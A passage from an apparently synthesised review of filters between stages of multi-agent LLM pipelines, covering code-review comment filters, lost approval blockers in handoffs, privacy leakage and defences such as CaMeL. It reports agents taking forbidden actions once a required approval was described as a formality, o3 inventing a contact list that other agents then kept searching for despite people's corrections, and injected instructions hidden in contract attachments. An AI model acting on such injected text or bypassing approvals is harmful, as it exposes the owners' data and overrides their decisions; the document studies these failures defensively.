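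At ByteDance, programmers didn't necessarily act on comments more often when the comments became more accurate. Over the first ten weeks of an 18-week period, precision improved, but the share of comments followed by a change stayed at around 15%. The share rose to about 20% after the team expanded its set of rules to 73 for Go, the programming language it tracked. From week 14, the team removed rules whose comments were often correct but rarely led to a change, and the share climbed to 26.7%. One such rule flagged an unexplained number in the code, which was correct by the company's standards but annoyed the programmer. The team had no comparison group, so other improvements may have contributed. Still, Uber's decision to suppress entire categories of comments looks sensible, since a check for factual errors would let correct but unwanted comments through.

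### What ByteDance's filter removed

BitsAI-CR, the ByteDance system, has two main stages. A model called RuleChecker, trained on 219 review rules, writes the comments. A second trained model, ReviewFilter, classifies each comment as one to keep or discard. A final step groups similar comments and keeps one from each group. The team added ReviewFilter because RuleChecker kept reporting faults that didn't exist, even after more training. In one case, it recommended removing an underscore from a name that didn't contain one.

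Sun and colleagues tested the system on 1,397 pieces of production code, 767 with a fault and 630 without. In the text of the paper, they report that the filter raised precision from 54.50% to 67.12%. Their table of results gives 57.03% and 65.59% instead, and shows that recall fell from 45.50% to 39.77%. The percentages in the table correspond to whole numbers of comments, so one can work out what the filter removed:

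| Type of fault | Right comments before | Right comments after | Wrong comments before | Wrong comments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code defects | 132 | 102 | 113 | 46 |
| Security | 20 | 19 | 14 | 12 |
| Maintainability and readability | 179 | 166 | 129 | 95 |
| Performance | 18 | 18 | 7 | 7 |
| All | 349 | 305 | 263 | 160 |

The filter removed 103 of the 263 wrong comments (39%) and 44 of the 349 correct ones (13%). Of those 44, 30 were about code defects, such as a missing check that could crash the program. The filter removed 23% of the correct comments about defects but only 7% of those about maintainability and readability, which matter less. It also removed wrong comments about defects more often than other wrong comments, so it was stricter with comments about defects in general.

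These counts depend on how the model Doubao-Pro classified comments as right or wrong. ByteDance had trained the same model further to make both RuleChecker and ReviewFilter, so it may make some of the same mistakes as they do. The paper doesn't report a human check of the classifications for this test.

The same table includes an earlier version of the system, whose training data didn't follow the 219 rules. Its first stage was much worse, with 1,196 of 1,438 comments wrong. The filter in that version removed about 11 wrong comments for every correct one, compared with only 2.3 when the first stage was better. This is the effect of cleaner input calculated in the first section, although the two versions of the filter may also have differed.

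ByteDance chose a strict filter. Sun and colleagues trained it in three ways and compared the results on another 400 comments, half of which appear to have been right. The version they chose removed 159 of the 200 wrong comments but also 62 of the 200 right ones. It had the highest precision and the lowest recall of the three. They explain that programmers who receive many comments tend to ignore them all, and that early mistakes damage trust in the tool.

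ByteDance's staff regularly label a sample of live comments and calculate precision before and after filtering. Over several months, precision rose from 27.9% to 62.6% for all generated comments and from 35.6% to 75.0% for those that passed the filter. The 75.0% in the paper's abstract is therefore the best week's result, not an average. Still, the comments that passed the filter were consistently more precise, which is the best evidence from any of the five companies that a filter improves what users see in a live system.

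The precision figure doesn't show how many correct comments the filter removed. Suppose RuleChecker writes 1,000 comments, 626 of them right. The filter could reach 75% precision by removing 165 wrong comments and no right ones, or by removing 230 wrong comments and 194 right ones. Telling these cases apart would take only labelled comments, which ByteDance presumably has, since it also measured precision before the filter. Sun and colleagues explain that they put precision first partly because measuring recall would require finding every fault in the code, including those that appear only after months of use. That difficulty applies to the whole system's recall, not to counting the correct comments the filter removes.

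### Replaying changes that had cost money

Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, traced 45 faults that had caused losses at the video company Kuaishou back to the code changes that introduced them. They ran their review pipeline on those changes and counted how often it pointed out the fault.

Three model reviewers first comment on the change. They score each of their own comments from 1 to 7 for whether it is trivial, whether the problem is real and how serious it is. The system drops comments with low scores for the first two and keeps each reviewer's five most serious ones. Another model, the meta-reviewer, keeps only comments that more than one reviewer made. Finally, a validator rereads the code, rescores the remaining comments and removes the weak ones.

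With Llama 3.1 405B in every role, adding the validator reduced the number of faults found from 14 to 9 out of 45 and the false alarm rate from 87.8% to 75.4%. Lu and colleagues count any comment that isn't about the known fault as a false alarm, even if it describes another real problem. They calculate the rate for each change and average over all 45. The published averages are consistent only if a change with no comments counts as having no false alarms, so a validator can lower the rate by removing every comment.

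On that reading, one can reconstruct what happened to the 45 changes in each version:

| Reviewers | Validator | Found the fault | Commented only on other things | Made no comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 405B | None | 14 | 30 | 1 |
| Llama 405B | Llama 405B | 9 | 30 | 6 |
| Llama 70B | None | 9 | 32 | 4 |
| Llama 70B | Llama 70B | 1 | 16 | 28 |
| Llama 70B | Llama 405B | 8 | 21 | 16 |

When the larger model checked its own comments, the pipeline found five fewer faults, and in 30 changes it still commented only on things other than the fault. In the changes where the pipeline did find the fault, the check reduced the average share of other comments from 68% to 44%. The smaller model was useless for checking its own comments because it removed nearly all of them. Its false alarm rate was low, at 37%, only because the system made no comment on 28 of the changes.

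The most encouraging result is in the last row, where the smaller model reviews and the larger one validates. The pipeline found eight faults instead of nine, and the number of changes with only irrelevant comments fell from 32 to 21. This suggests that a team with one strong model should use it for the filter rather than the first draft. But the sample is small, and the pattern doesn't hold for every model. With Mistral Large in every role, the pipeline found as many faults with the validator as without it, and the false alarm rate fell from 91% to 87%.

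Lu and colleagues believe that validators reject good comments because of mistakes passed on from earlier stages, small errors in a comment's position, limits on input length and random variation in the scores. A filter may treat a comment's attachment to the wrong line as evidence that the comment is false, even though a programmer may still find the comment easily.

The experiment shows how many faults filtering loses more clearly than any of the live reports, but it isn't a deployment test. Every change contained a costly fault, so the results don't show how many false alarms the pipeline would raise on sound changes, which are far more common. A team at the company already uses the system, but all the false alarm rates and counts above come from the replay.

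### Knowing when to say nothing

In *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026) studied Kleene, a live system that records what it discards. They built it at GA technologies, a Japanese real-estate technology company. Programmers run Kleene on their code before colleagues review the code. One of its agents applies rules that a model has extracted from human reviewers' past comments.

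The agent reports a problem only if it answers yes to three questions. Could the problem cause a fault in production or a burden later? Does it affect other people who write the same kind of code? Would the reasons persuade the programmer? If any answer is no, the agent withholds the comment, but Kleene saves it.

Over 65 days, the agent wrote 1,799 comments based on these rules and withheld 906 of them, or 50.4%. Another eight were withheld under an older procedure. Of the remaining 885, 190 led to a recorded change in the code. Asada and colleagues warn that the count doesn't show whether the agent was right to withhold the other comments. They read 12 withheld comments closely, and none had asked for a change, so withholding them probably did no harm. But they chose the 12 from rules that had also produced a visible comment, and the sample is too small to estimate an error rate for all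 906.

The rules themselves pass through several filters before Kleene uses them. The company collected 3,579 discussions from past reviews and ended up with 544 rules. One filter hides the human comment and gives a model up to three attempts to make the same point unaided. If the model succeeds, Kleene discards the discussion, because a rule would add nothing. Two later checks test whether the agent, given the new rule, comments on the original change and on an invented example.

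Neither check includes a change that the agent should stay silent about, so a rule that made the agent object to every change could pass both. Engineers make the same mistake when they test a filter only on faulty items, because they learn how many faults it catches but not how many good items it rejects.

Asada and colleagues later tested five rules on 20 constructed changes. Ten called for a comment. In the other ten, the rule didn't apply or one of its exceptions did, so the agent should not have commented.

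| What the agent received | Problems reported, of 10 | Unwanted requests, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3 | 4 |
| The original discussion, unedited | 8 | 6 |
| The extracted rule | 10 | 4 |

The rules made the agent report more real problems, but they neither added nor prevented unwanted requests. In two of the four cases with a rule, the agent recognised that the rule didn't apply but still asked for a similar change for other reasons. There were very few cases, and the researchers could see the rules when they constructed the changes, which may have favoured the rules.

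Rules that passed the filters also weren't necessarily useful. Of the 464 rules that had a chance to apply, only 94 led to a recorded change, and the agent never cited 205. The researchers tried to predict from a rule's length and format which ones to keep. The half they predicted would be better contained 53.8% of the rules that later produced a visible comment. A random half would have contained 49.2%, and the difference could be due to chance. In this case, trying the rules in live use was more informative than filtering them again beforehand.

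### Checks on other kinds of work

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed teams that run agents in many fields. Of these teams, 74% had people check outputs, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used rules. The figures cover checks during development as well as in live use, and they measure how common each method is, not how well it works.

Interviewees in the same study describe a review process that could supply the missing evidence. A model scores its confidence in each response, and experts review all the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Their decisions show how often the model gives low scores to good responses and high scores to bad ones. A team that records these decisions could calculate both of its filter's error rates without a separate experiment. If the contract pipeline from the first section worked this way, lawyers would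 read every low-scoring summary and perhaps one in twenty of the rest.

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compares such checks on live conversations with business agents. For one agent, reviewers had to decide whether it had completed its task:

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 66.7% | 53.8% | 75.6% |
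| People alone | 51.3% | 73.1% | 67.9% |
| People with the model | 71.4% | 76.9% | 82.1% |

The model missed more completed tasks than people did, while people marked more unfinished tasks as complete. Together they did better on all three measures. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 78 cases, so the differences may be unreliable. The reviews took place after the conversations and measured the agent's performance. They show how well a reviewer could judge live work, but not what would happen if its verdict decided which work reached the customer.

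Neither study compares the same pipeline with and without a filter, and the systems from earlier sections don't provide that comparison either. The results for Microsoft's security rule pipeline include how many candidates each stage removed, but not how many of those were good. The results for the clinical trial extraction system include how many correct values its verifier removed, which most of the code review reports lack, but that count comes from a test against reference answers rather than from daily use.

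### The price of a missed comment

Strict filters suit code review because removing a useful comment usually leaves programmers no worse off than without the tool. Colleagues still read the change, and automated tests still run. A wrong comment wastes a programmer's time and makes them more likely to ignore the next one. An experienced reviewer at Kuaishou told Lu and colleagues that "even one false positive can erode trust."

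In ByteDance's offline test, the filter removed 103 wrong comments and 44 right ones. By a rough calculation, it did more good than harm if a wrong comment does at least 0.43 times as much damage as the loss of a right one. That seems plausible when the lost comment is about naming, but it is less obvious for the 30 lost comments about code defects. Kuaishou attributes 30% of its most serious incidents in 2022, each of which cost over $350,000, to simple faults that review should have caught.

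A filter's mistakes matter more if people start to rely on the tool. Atlassian presents the 35.6% drop in human comments as a saving, and it may be one if Rovo Dev now makes the same points. But if people write fewer comments because they read less carefully, the faults that the filter hides may go unnoticed. Atlassian's figures don't show which explanation is right. Bond expects Uber to approve some changes automatically soon, which would remove the human reader for those changes.

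Uber already sends some of uReview's comments to the agents that write the code, which is closer to the pipelines in the rest of the literature. According to the AI Engineer transcript, Bond argued that these comments need to be more accurate than those for people. An agent may act on a wrong comment, ask for another review and then have to undo its work. But it will also fix a hundred trivial points that would annoy a person. A filter for agents should therefore concentrate on removing false comments and can let through more of the trivial ones. Agents also don't supply the ratings and complaints that Uber used to improve its filters, so the company would need another source of labels.

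In a medical or legal pipeline, the next reader often has only what the filter kept. If a filter drops a true allergy from a patient's summary, the doctor may prescribe a drug the patient is allergic to, whereas a falsely recorded allergy may only lead to a different prescription. Suppose keeping a false entry does one unit of harm and losing a true one does ten. A filter with ByteDance's results would then prevent 103 units of harm and cause 440.

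## Do filters between agents make a pipeline safer?

Safety takes more than accuracy, because a pipeline can get every fact right and still do something its owner has forbidden. Filters should keep prohibitions in force, so that no stage acts before the right person has approved the action. They should keep private data away from stages and people that don't need it. They should also stop false or hostile content from steering the agents that read it later.

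These aims can conflict. Suppose the legal department hasn't yet approved the liability clause in a supplier's contract, the contract lists the supplier's bank details, and an attachment contains an instruction for any AI system to recommend signing. The filter after the extraction stage should pass on the fact that approval is missing, remove the bank details, and prevent later stages from obeying the instruction. A filter that shortens its input would probably remove the bank details, but it might also remove the fact that approval is missing.

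Filters tuned for relevance or brevity are especially likely to remove prohibitions. A relevance filter keeps what helps the next stage complete its task, so it may drop a notice that approval is missing, which only hinders the task. A brevity filter may keep "legal approval is still outstanding" but drop the instruction to stop. A check for factual errors won't detect that omission, because the remaining statement is still true.

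The loss is also hard to see. A summary that omits a prohibition looks the same as one for a contract that nobody has objected to, whereas a missing notice period leaves an obvious gap. Even a low rate of loss adds up over several stages. If each condensing stage keeps a given blocker 95% of the time, about one blocker in seven is lost after three stages.

### When a requirement becomes a remark

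Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one at ByteDance, studied this kind of loss in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. In their main example, an agent has to send a vendor summary outside the company before a deadline. A reviewing agent correctly reports that the required security approval is missing. In the handoff, the approval is then described as "a formality that will be completed after" and one that shouldn't block the deadline. The executor, the agent that acts, acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

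The experiment's 1,296 episodes covered tasks such as exporting customer data, sharing restricted documents and changing audit logs. In each episode, a reviewer with the full record identified a blocker, a generator wrote the handoff, and an executor chose an action from a fixed list. The reviewer found the blocker every time, so any failure arose at a later stage.

In 336 control episodes, the handoff carried the blocker forward unaltered, and the executor never chose a forbidden action. In the other episodes, Sun and colleagues induced a particular change in the handoff. They counted a blocker as weakened if the handoff left it out, put it off, presented it as a caveat or lost the details needed to act on it. The main results were as follows:

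| What the handoff did | Episodes | Blockers weakened | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried the blocker forward unaltered | 336 | 0% | 0% |
| Left the approval for a later stage to settle | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Cited a similar earlier case | 120 | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Put an existing plan before the blocker | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 72 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
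| Condensed the record repeatedly | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Condensed the record but kept its fields | 72 | 27.8% | 0% |

Repeatedly condensing handoffs weakened nearly every blocker, but it led to about half as many forbidden actions as deferring responsibility. One possible reason is that a deferring handoff can add a reason to proceed. In one example, the handoff left in an old note that looked like an authorization and made no one in particular responsible for checking. Condensing mostly removes information, and almost half of the condensed handoffs still included the safe alternative, which the executor could choose.

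Condensing a handoff can also make an action seem approved when it isn't. In another example, a condensed handoff left out that an approval applied only to the original ticket, so the approval seemed to cover a copy too.

In another test with 48 episodes per version, a light summary weakened 25% of the blockers but led to no forbidden actions. An ordinary two-step handoff weakened all of them, and 54.2% of the episodes ended in a forbidden action. That rate was 83.3% with three steps and 79.2% with four. The longer versions also presented delivery as something everyone had agreed on, and that pressure may have raised their rates as much as the extra condensing did.

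Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. The paper's results by model imply that 219 of the 272 forbidden actions came from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which accounted for a third of the episodes. When the handoff had altered the blocker, DeepSeek took the forbidden action in 68% of episodes, and the other four models took it in 8%. GPT-5.4 mini never took a forbidden action, although 49 of the handoffs in its episodes had weakened the blocker.

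More reasoning reduced forbidden actions in only one of three comparisons. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose them more often with extended reasoning (58.3%) than without it (43.1%). In a smaller validation test, GPT-5.4 chose them in 17.6% of episodes with reasoning and in none without it, while DeepSeek V4 Flash chose them less often with reasoning (36.8%) than without it (50.0%).

### Repairing the handoff or checking the action

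Sun and colleagues then tested two remedies on the same 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged. The first repaired the handoff by restoring four fields. In the vendor example, these would record that the agent must not send the summary, that the security approval is missing, who can grant it, and that the agent should request it instead. The second left the handoff unchanged and told the executor to check for authorization before acting. Each version had 128 runs.

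| | Executor recognized the blocker | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four fields restored | 99.2% | 0% |
| Three fields restored, without the stop label | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| Executor told to check for visible authorization | 77.3% | 1.6% |
| Executor given the result of a permission lookup | 82.8% | 0% |

Restoring the fields also replaced the handoff's recommended action with the safe one, so part of the improvement came from telling the executor what to do. A separate test shows more clearly which field matters. Without repair, 81.2% of episodes ended in a forbidden action. Adding only the fact that approval was missing lowered this to 73.4%, while adding only the label telling the executor to stop lowered it to zero. An engineer who can protect just one field should protect that label.

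The authorization check prevented nearly all forbidden actions, but 95.3% of the handoffs remained damaged. A later stage that reads the same handoff without making that check may still take the forbidden action. This risk is plausible but unmeasured, since Sun and colleagues didn't pass the damaged handoffs to another agent. A pipeline whose stages all reuse the same record needs both the check and the repair. If only the last stage can act, the check matters more, because it works even when every earlier stage has lost the blocker.

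The experiment can't show how often prohibitions weaken in ordinary pipelines, because the tasks were synthetic and Sun and colleagues deliberately induced the changes to the handoffs. They also told the executor to trust the handoff and to treat caveats as no obstacle, so an executor that went ahead after reading about a "formality" was following its instructions. In the main experiment, a single model call simulated the several stages of repeated condensing. A small test with agents that ran in sequence gave a similar result, with 13 of 16 episodes ending in a forbidden action after repeated condensing.

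A more serious gap is that every task contained a valid blocker. An executor that refused to do anything would have had a perfect score, so the strictest checks could have reached 0% while producing many false rejects. Maat's false alarms show that this is a real possibility. A fair test would include tasks in which somebody had already granted the approval, and count how often the executor stopped anyway.

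The scoring seems reasonably sound. It combined fixed code with the generator's own assessment of its handoff, but five model judges, blind to the conditions, matched its results on about 93% of the handoffs they could classify.

### What private data escapes along a chain

Losing information at the boundaries between stages helps protect privacy. By the data processing inequality, a stage that reads only a message can't learn more about a secret than the message contains. But a message can reveal a secret without stating it. If the pipeline recommends rejecting every contract above €50,000, a supplier who sees enough recommendations can work out the company's spending limit.

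Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured such leakage in chains of two to five agents. Each agent had its own secret, such as a private prompt or an internal rule. The leakage of agent *i* is I(Oᵢ;Sᵢ), the mutual information between its output Oᵢ and its secret Sᵢ. Nobody can compute this exactly for long texts, so they trained a small neural network to distinguish real pairs of output and secret from shuffled ones. The better the network does, the more the output must reveal about the secret. They also trained an adversary to guess the secrets from the outputs.

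The results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, are typical. The control is a training method that penalizes leakage.

| Agents | Average leakage, without and with control | Secrets guessed, without and with control | Task success, without and with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49, 0.06 | 58%, 19% | 95%, 89% |
| 3 | 0.70, 0.08 | 67%, 22% | 93%, 87% |
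| 4 | 0.90, 0.10 | 74%, 26% | 90%, 84% |
| 5 | 1.05, 0.14 | 79%, 30% | 87%, 81% |

The fourth agent was meant to rewrite the text to reveal less, and the fifth to check that the result complied with privacy rules. Asif and Amiri had in effect added two privacy filters to the chain, and measured leakage rose with each one. This is a reason not to assume that an agent protects privacy just because it has been prompted to. It doesn't prove that the filters exposed the earlier agents' secrets, because each filter also brought a secret of its own that it could leak.

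Asif and Amiri also give a theoretical reason why long chains leak. They prove that if each of *N* agents leaks at most *ε* about its own secret, and the secrets are independent, the final output reveals at most (2ᴺ − 1)*ε* about all the secrets together. For five agents the bound is 31*ε*. They interpret the bound as exponential amplification.

However, an upper limit doesn't show how much a chain actually leaks, and the same assumptions lead to a much lower one. The final output can reveal at most *ε* about the last agent's secret. Everything it reveals about the other secrets must have come through the previous agent's output, so it can't exceed what that output already revealed:

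I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ *ε* + I(O_{N−1}; S₁, …, S_{N−1})

Applying this step to each agent gives a limit of *Nε*, or 5*ε* for five agents. Total leakage can therefore grow at most in proportion to the number of agents, rather than doubling at every stage. The measurements don't test either limit, because they average how much each agent reveals about its own secret, not how much the final output reveals about all the secrets.

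During training, the control adds a penalty for estimated leakage. It lowered task success by 4 to 8 percentage points across the models and benchmarks. That loss may be acceptable for medical records, but the control requires access to the weights of every model in the chain, so an engineer can't place it at a boundary like a filter. With five agents, the adversary still guessed 30% of the secrets.

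The task figures are also hard to reconcile, so it is uncertain how much the control hurts task performance. A model that gave equal probability to five possible answers would have a cross-entropy loss of about 1.6 (the loss is higher when the model gives the right answers less probability). Without the control, the five-agent chain had a loss of 1.88, yet it supposedly answered 87% of the questions correctly. All the models were small, and the secrets in the medical test were prompts and internal settings, not patients' data.

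### Keeping a false claim from spreading

A filter against false claims has to stop them before later agents accept them as fact. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a filter that intercepts every message between agents, splits it into single claims, and compares each one with a record of claims it has already confirmed. The filter lets through claims that the record supports. If the record contradicts a claim, the filter returns the message to its sender for revision, along with the conflicting evidence.

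Most of the difficulty comes from claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. In its Speed mode, the filter passes these on with a warning and doesn't add them to the confirmed record. In Balanced mode, it checks them against outside evidence if they come from influential agents, such as those that summarize or decide. In Strict mode, it checks all of them. If a contradicted claim comes back too many times, the filter drops it so the pipeline can continue.

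Xie and colleagues planted one false claim in each run and varied how convincing it sounded. They ran tests in data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge on three agent frameworks. They compared the filter with agents that reviewed their own messages and with two existing defences. One, AGrail, judges whole messages, and the other restricts which agent may act next.

| Defence | Result free of the planted claim | Result free of the claim and usable | Average tokens in usable runs |
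|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Filter, Speed mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Filter, Balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Filter, Strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Restricted routing | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

AGrail kept the false claim out of 79% of the results, but only 11% were also usable. It replaces any message it flags as unsafe with a placeholder, so the next agent often has nothing to work with. Safety tests that count only harmful results can therefore favour a filter that breaks the pipeline, much as Maat's first scoring code favoured one that halted it. AGrail's token figure is also misleading because it covers only the usable runs. If the other runs used about as many tokens, AGrail used around 181,000 tokens per usable result, compared with 24,000 for the Speed mode.

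Checking claims individually appears to have been important. When Xie and colleagues made the filter judge whole messages instead, it kept the planted claim out of only 40% of the results. When the filter could detect false claims but not block or return them, the share fell to 3.1%, about the same as with no defence (2.2%), although this version still used 34,991 tokens.

The averages make the filter look somewhat better than it is. A third of the settings used a plainly stated false claim, which seldom spread even without a defence. Leaving these out lowers the average for the Speed mode from 89% to 86% and for the Strict mode from 94% to 93%. Results also varied between the three frameworks. On MetaGPT, the only one whose agents work in a chain, the Strict mode kept the claim out of 95% to 100% of results. On LangGraph, where a supervising agent directs the others, the lowest rates were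 76.7% for the Strict mode and 58.3% for the Speed mode.

The Speed mode's average is surprisingly high for a filter that blocks only contradictions, probably because many of the planted claims conflicted with something already in the record, such as the task description. A false claim about something the record doesn't cover would pass with a warning, which the next agent might ignore. Strict mode would check the claim against a knowledge base that Xie and colleagues built themselves, but a working pipeline may not have one that covers its subject as well. They also planted a false claim in every run, so the results don't show how often the filter blocks sound work in a run without one.

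### Letting agents read text without obeying it

Hostile text may contain instructions as well as false claims. Determined attackers have defeated filters that rely on a model's learned judgement, and such filters can't guarantee that they will catch the next attack. Another approach is to design the pipeline so that it can't carry out instructions from outside text, even if every model that reads them is fooled.

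The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data but can't use any tools. A separate program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and applies security rules before each tool call.

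Suppose a purchasing manager asks such a system to find the notice period in a contract and email it to her. The privileged model writes a plan that opens the contract, uses the quarantined model to extract the number of days, and sends it to the manager's address. If the contract contains an instruction to send the whole file to somebody else, the quarantined model may read that instruction, but it can't add a step to the plan. The recipient's address comes from the manager's request, and a rule can block the program from using an address that came from the contract.

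*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attempts to insert instructions on AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents that use tools, while its task performance remained comparable. The paper does not give the figures needed to judge how much performance CaMeL gave up. Reid and colleagues have since recommended the same design in their 2026 practical framework, under the name "plan-as-code".

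Even when data is separated from instructions, the data can be false. A dishonest supplier could write a false notice period into an attachment, and the quarantined model could return it as a valid number, so the pipeline still needs to check the number against the contract itself. The privileged model also has to write the plan without seeing the untrusted text, which is difficult if the user asks it to follow the instructions in an email.

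The same program could protect prohibitions. If a rule requires a recorded approval before any contract goes out, the program can check for that record when the agent tries to send the contract. The check works even if an earlier stage called the approval a formality. Sun and colleagues' permission lookup worked similarly, although it only informed the executor and couldn't stop it.

### Which proposed controls have evidence behind them?

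Reid and colleagues recommend dozens of controls for organizations that run every agent in a system themselves. They draw on other people's research and on consultation with industry instead of testing the controls, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. The studies described so far test several of them, at least in part:

| Control | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Handoffs with fixed fields | Sun and colleagues, condensed records that kept their fields | No forbidden actions in 72 episodes, but 27.8% of blockers weakened |
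| New authorization check before each sensitive action | Sun and colleagues, prompts and a simulated permission lookup | Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to between 0% and 1.6% |
| Checks on intermediate outputs, with power to send them back | Xie and colleagues, planted false claims | 88% to 93% of results usable and free of the claim |
| Plan-as-code | CaMeL on AgentDojo | Nearly all inserted instructions failed |
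| Regular comparison with an outside source | Bu and colleagues, mathematics problems | Higher accuracy, no test of safety |
| Different models for different agents | Kohli; Hossain and colleagues | Models from different companies still shared many errors |

Reid and colleagues consider handoffs with fixed fields one of the most valuable controls. In their example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on in plain language, and the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, so it books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the handoff had used a form, the empty fields for departure airport and seat class would have stopped the booking until the chatbot asked the contractor.

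However, a form protects only the information its designer included. In Bu and colleagues' experiments, lists that left out the relationships between quantities did more damage than prose. For safety, the form needs a field for unresolved blockers, and the receiving stage should treat an empty field as an unanswered question. Reading it as "no blockers" would hide the loss the form was meant to prevent.

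Another recommendation is to label shared files and claims with their origin, so that later agents can tell a verified fact from something another agent made up. Reid and colleagues illustrate the need for this with AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look it up, Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

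The agents came from different companies, so variety alone didn't prevent the mistake. A label showing that Sonnet had created the file without a source might have helped, but nobody has rerun the episode with labels. The nearest test is of Xie and colleagues' filter, which keeps unverified claims out of its confirmed record, but their results don't isolate that feature's effect.

There is less evidence for the recommended privacy controls. Reid and colleagues advise giving each agent only the data that it may pass on, and keeping a separate context for each task and user. They also suggest giving agents placeholders instead of real values. In the contract pipeline, the agents would see a label such as "supplier account 1", and fixed code would insert the account number only after checking that the recipient may see it. This should work better than instructing a model not to reveal private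 data. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which models summarizing meetings leaked private information about 40% of the time despite being explicitly told not to. Asif and Amiri's experiment did not test placeholders or separate contexts.

Placeholders hide only the values that somebody has thought to replace. A summary with no account number may still reveal that a supplier is in financial trouble. Inspecting the final output could catch some of these cases, but Reid and colleagues regard it as a last line of defence because private information can take so many forms in ordinary language.

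Other controls limit what an agent can do. When one agent delegates work to another, it should pass on only the permissions that the task requires. If somebody shuts down the agent in charge, its sub-agents should stop too. Both are established principles of computer security and are likely to help, but none of the experiments above measures their effect in a chain of language models.

Reid and colleagues also advise organizations to test the people who supervise the agents. They suggest slipping known errors into the queue of items awaiting approval, counting how many the reviewers catch under their normal workload, and limiting the number of items each person reviews. The human Verifiers in the TeamBench pilot approved flawed work too, so an organization shouldn't assume that a final human review will catch what its filters miss.
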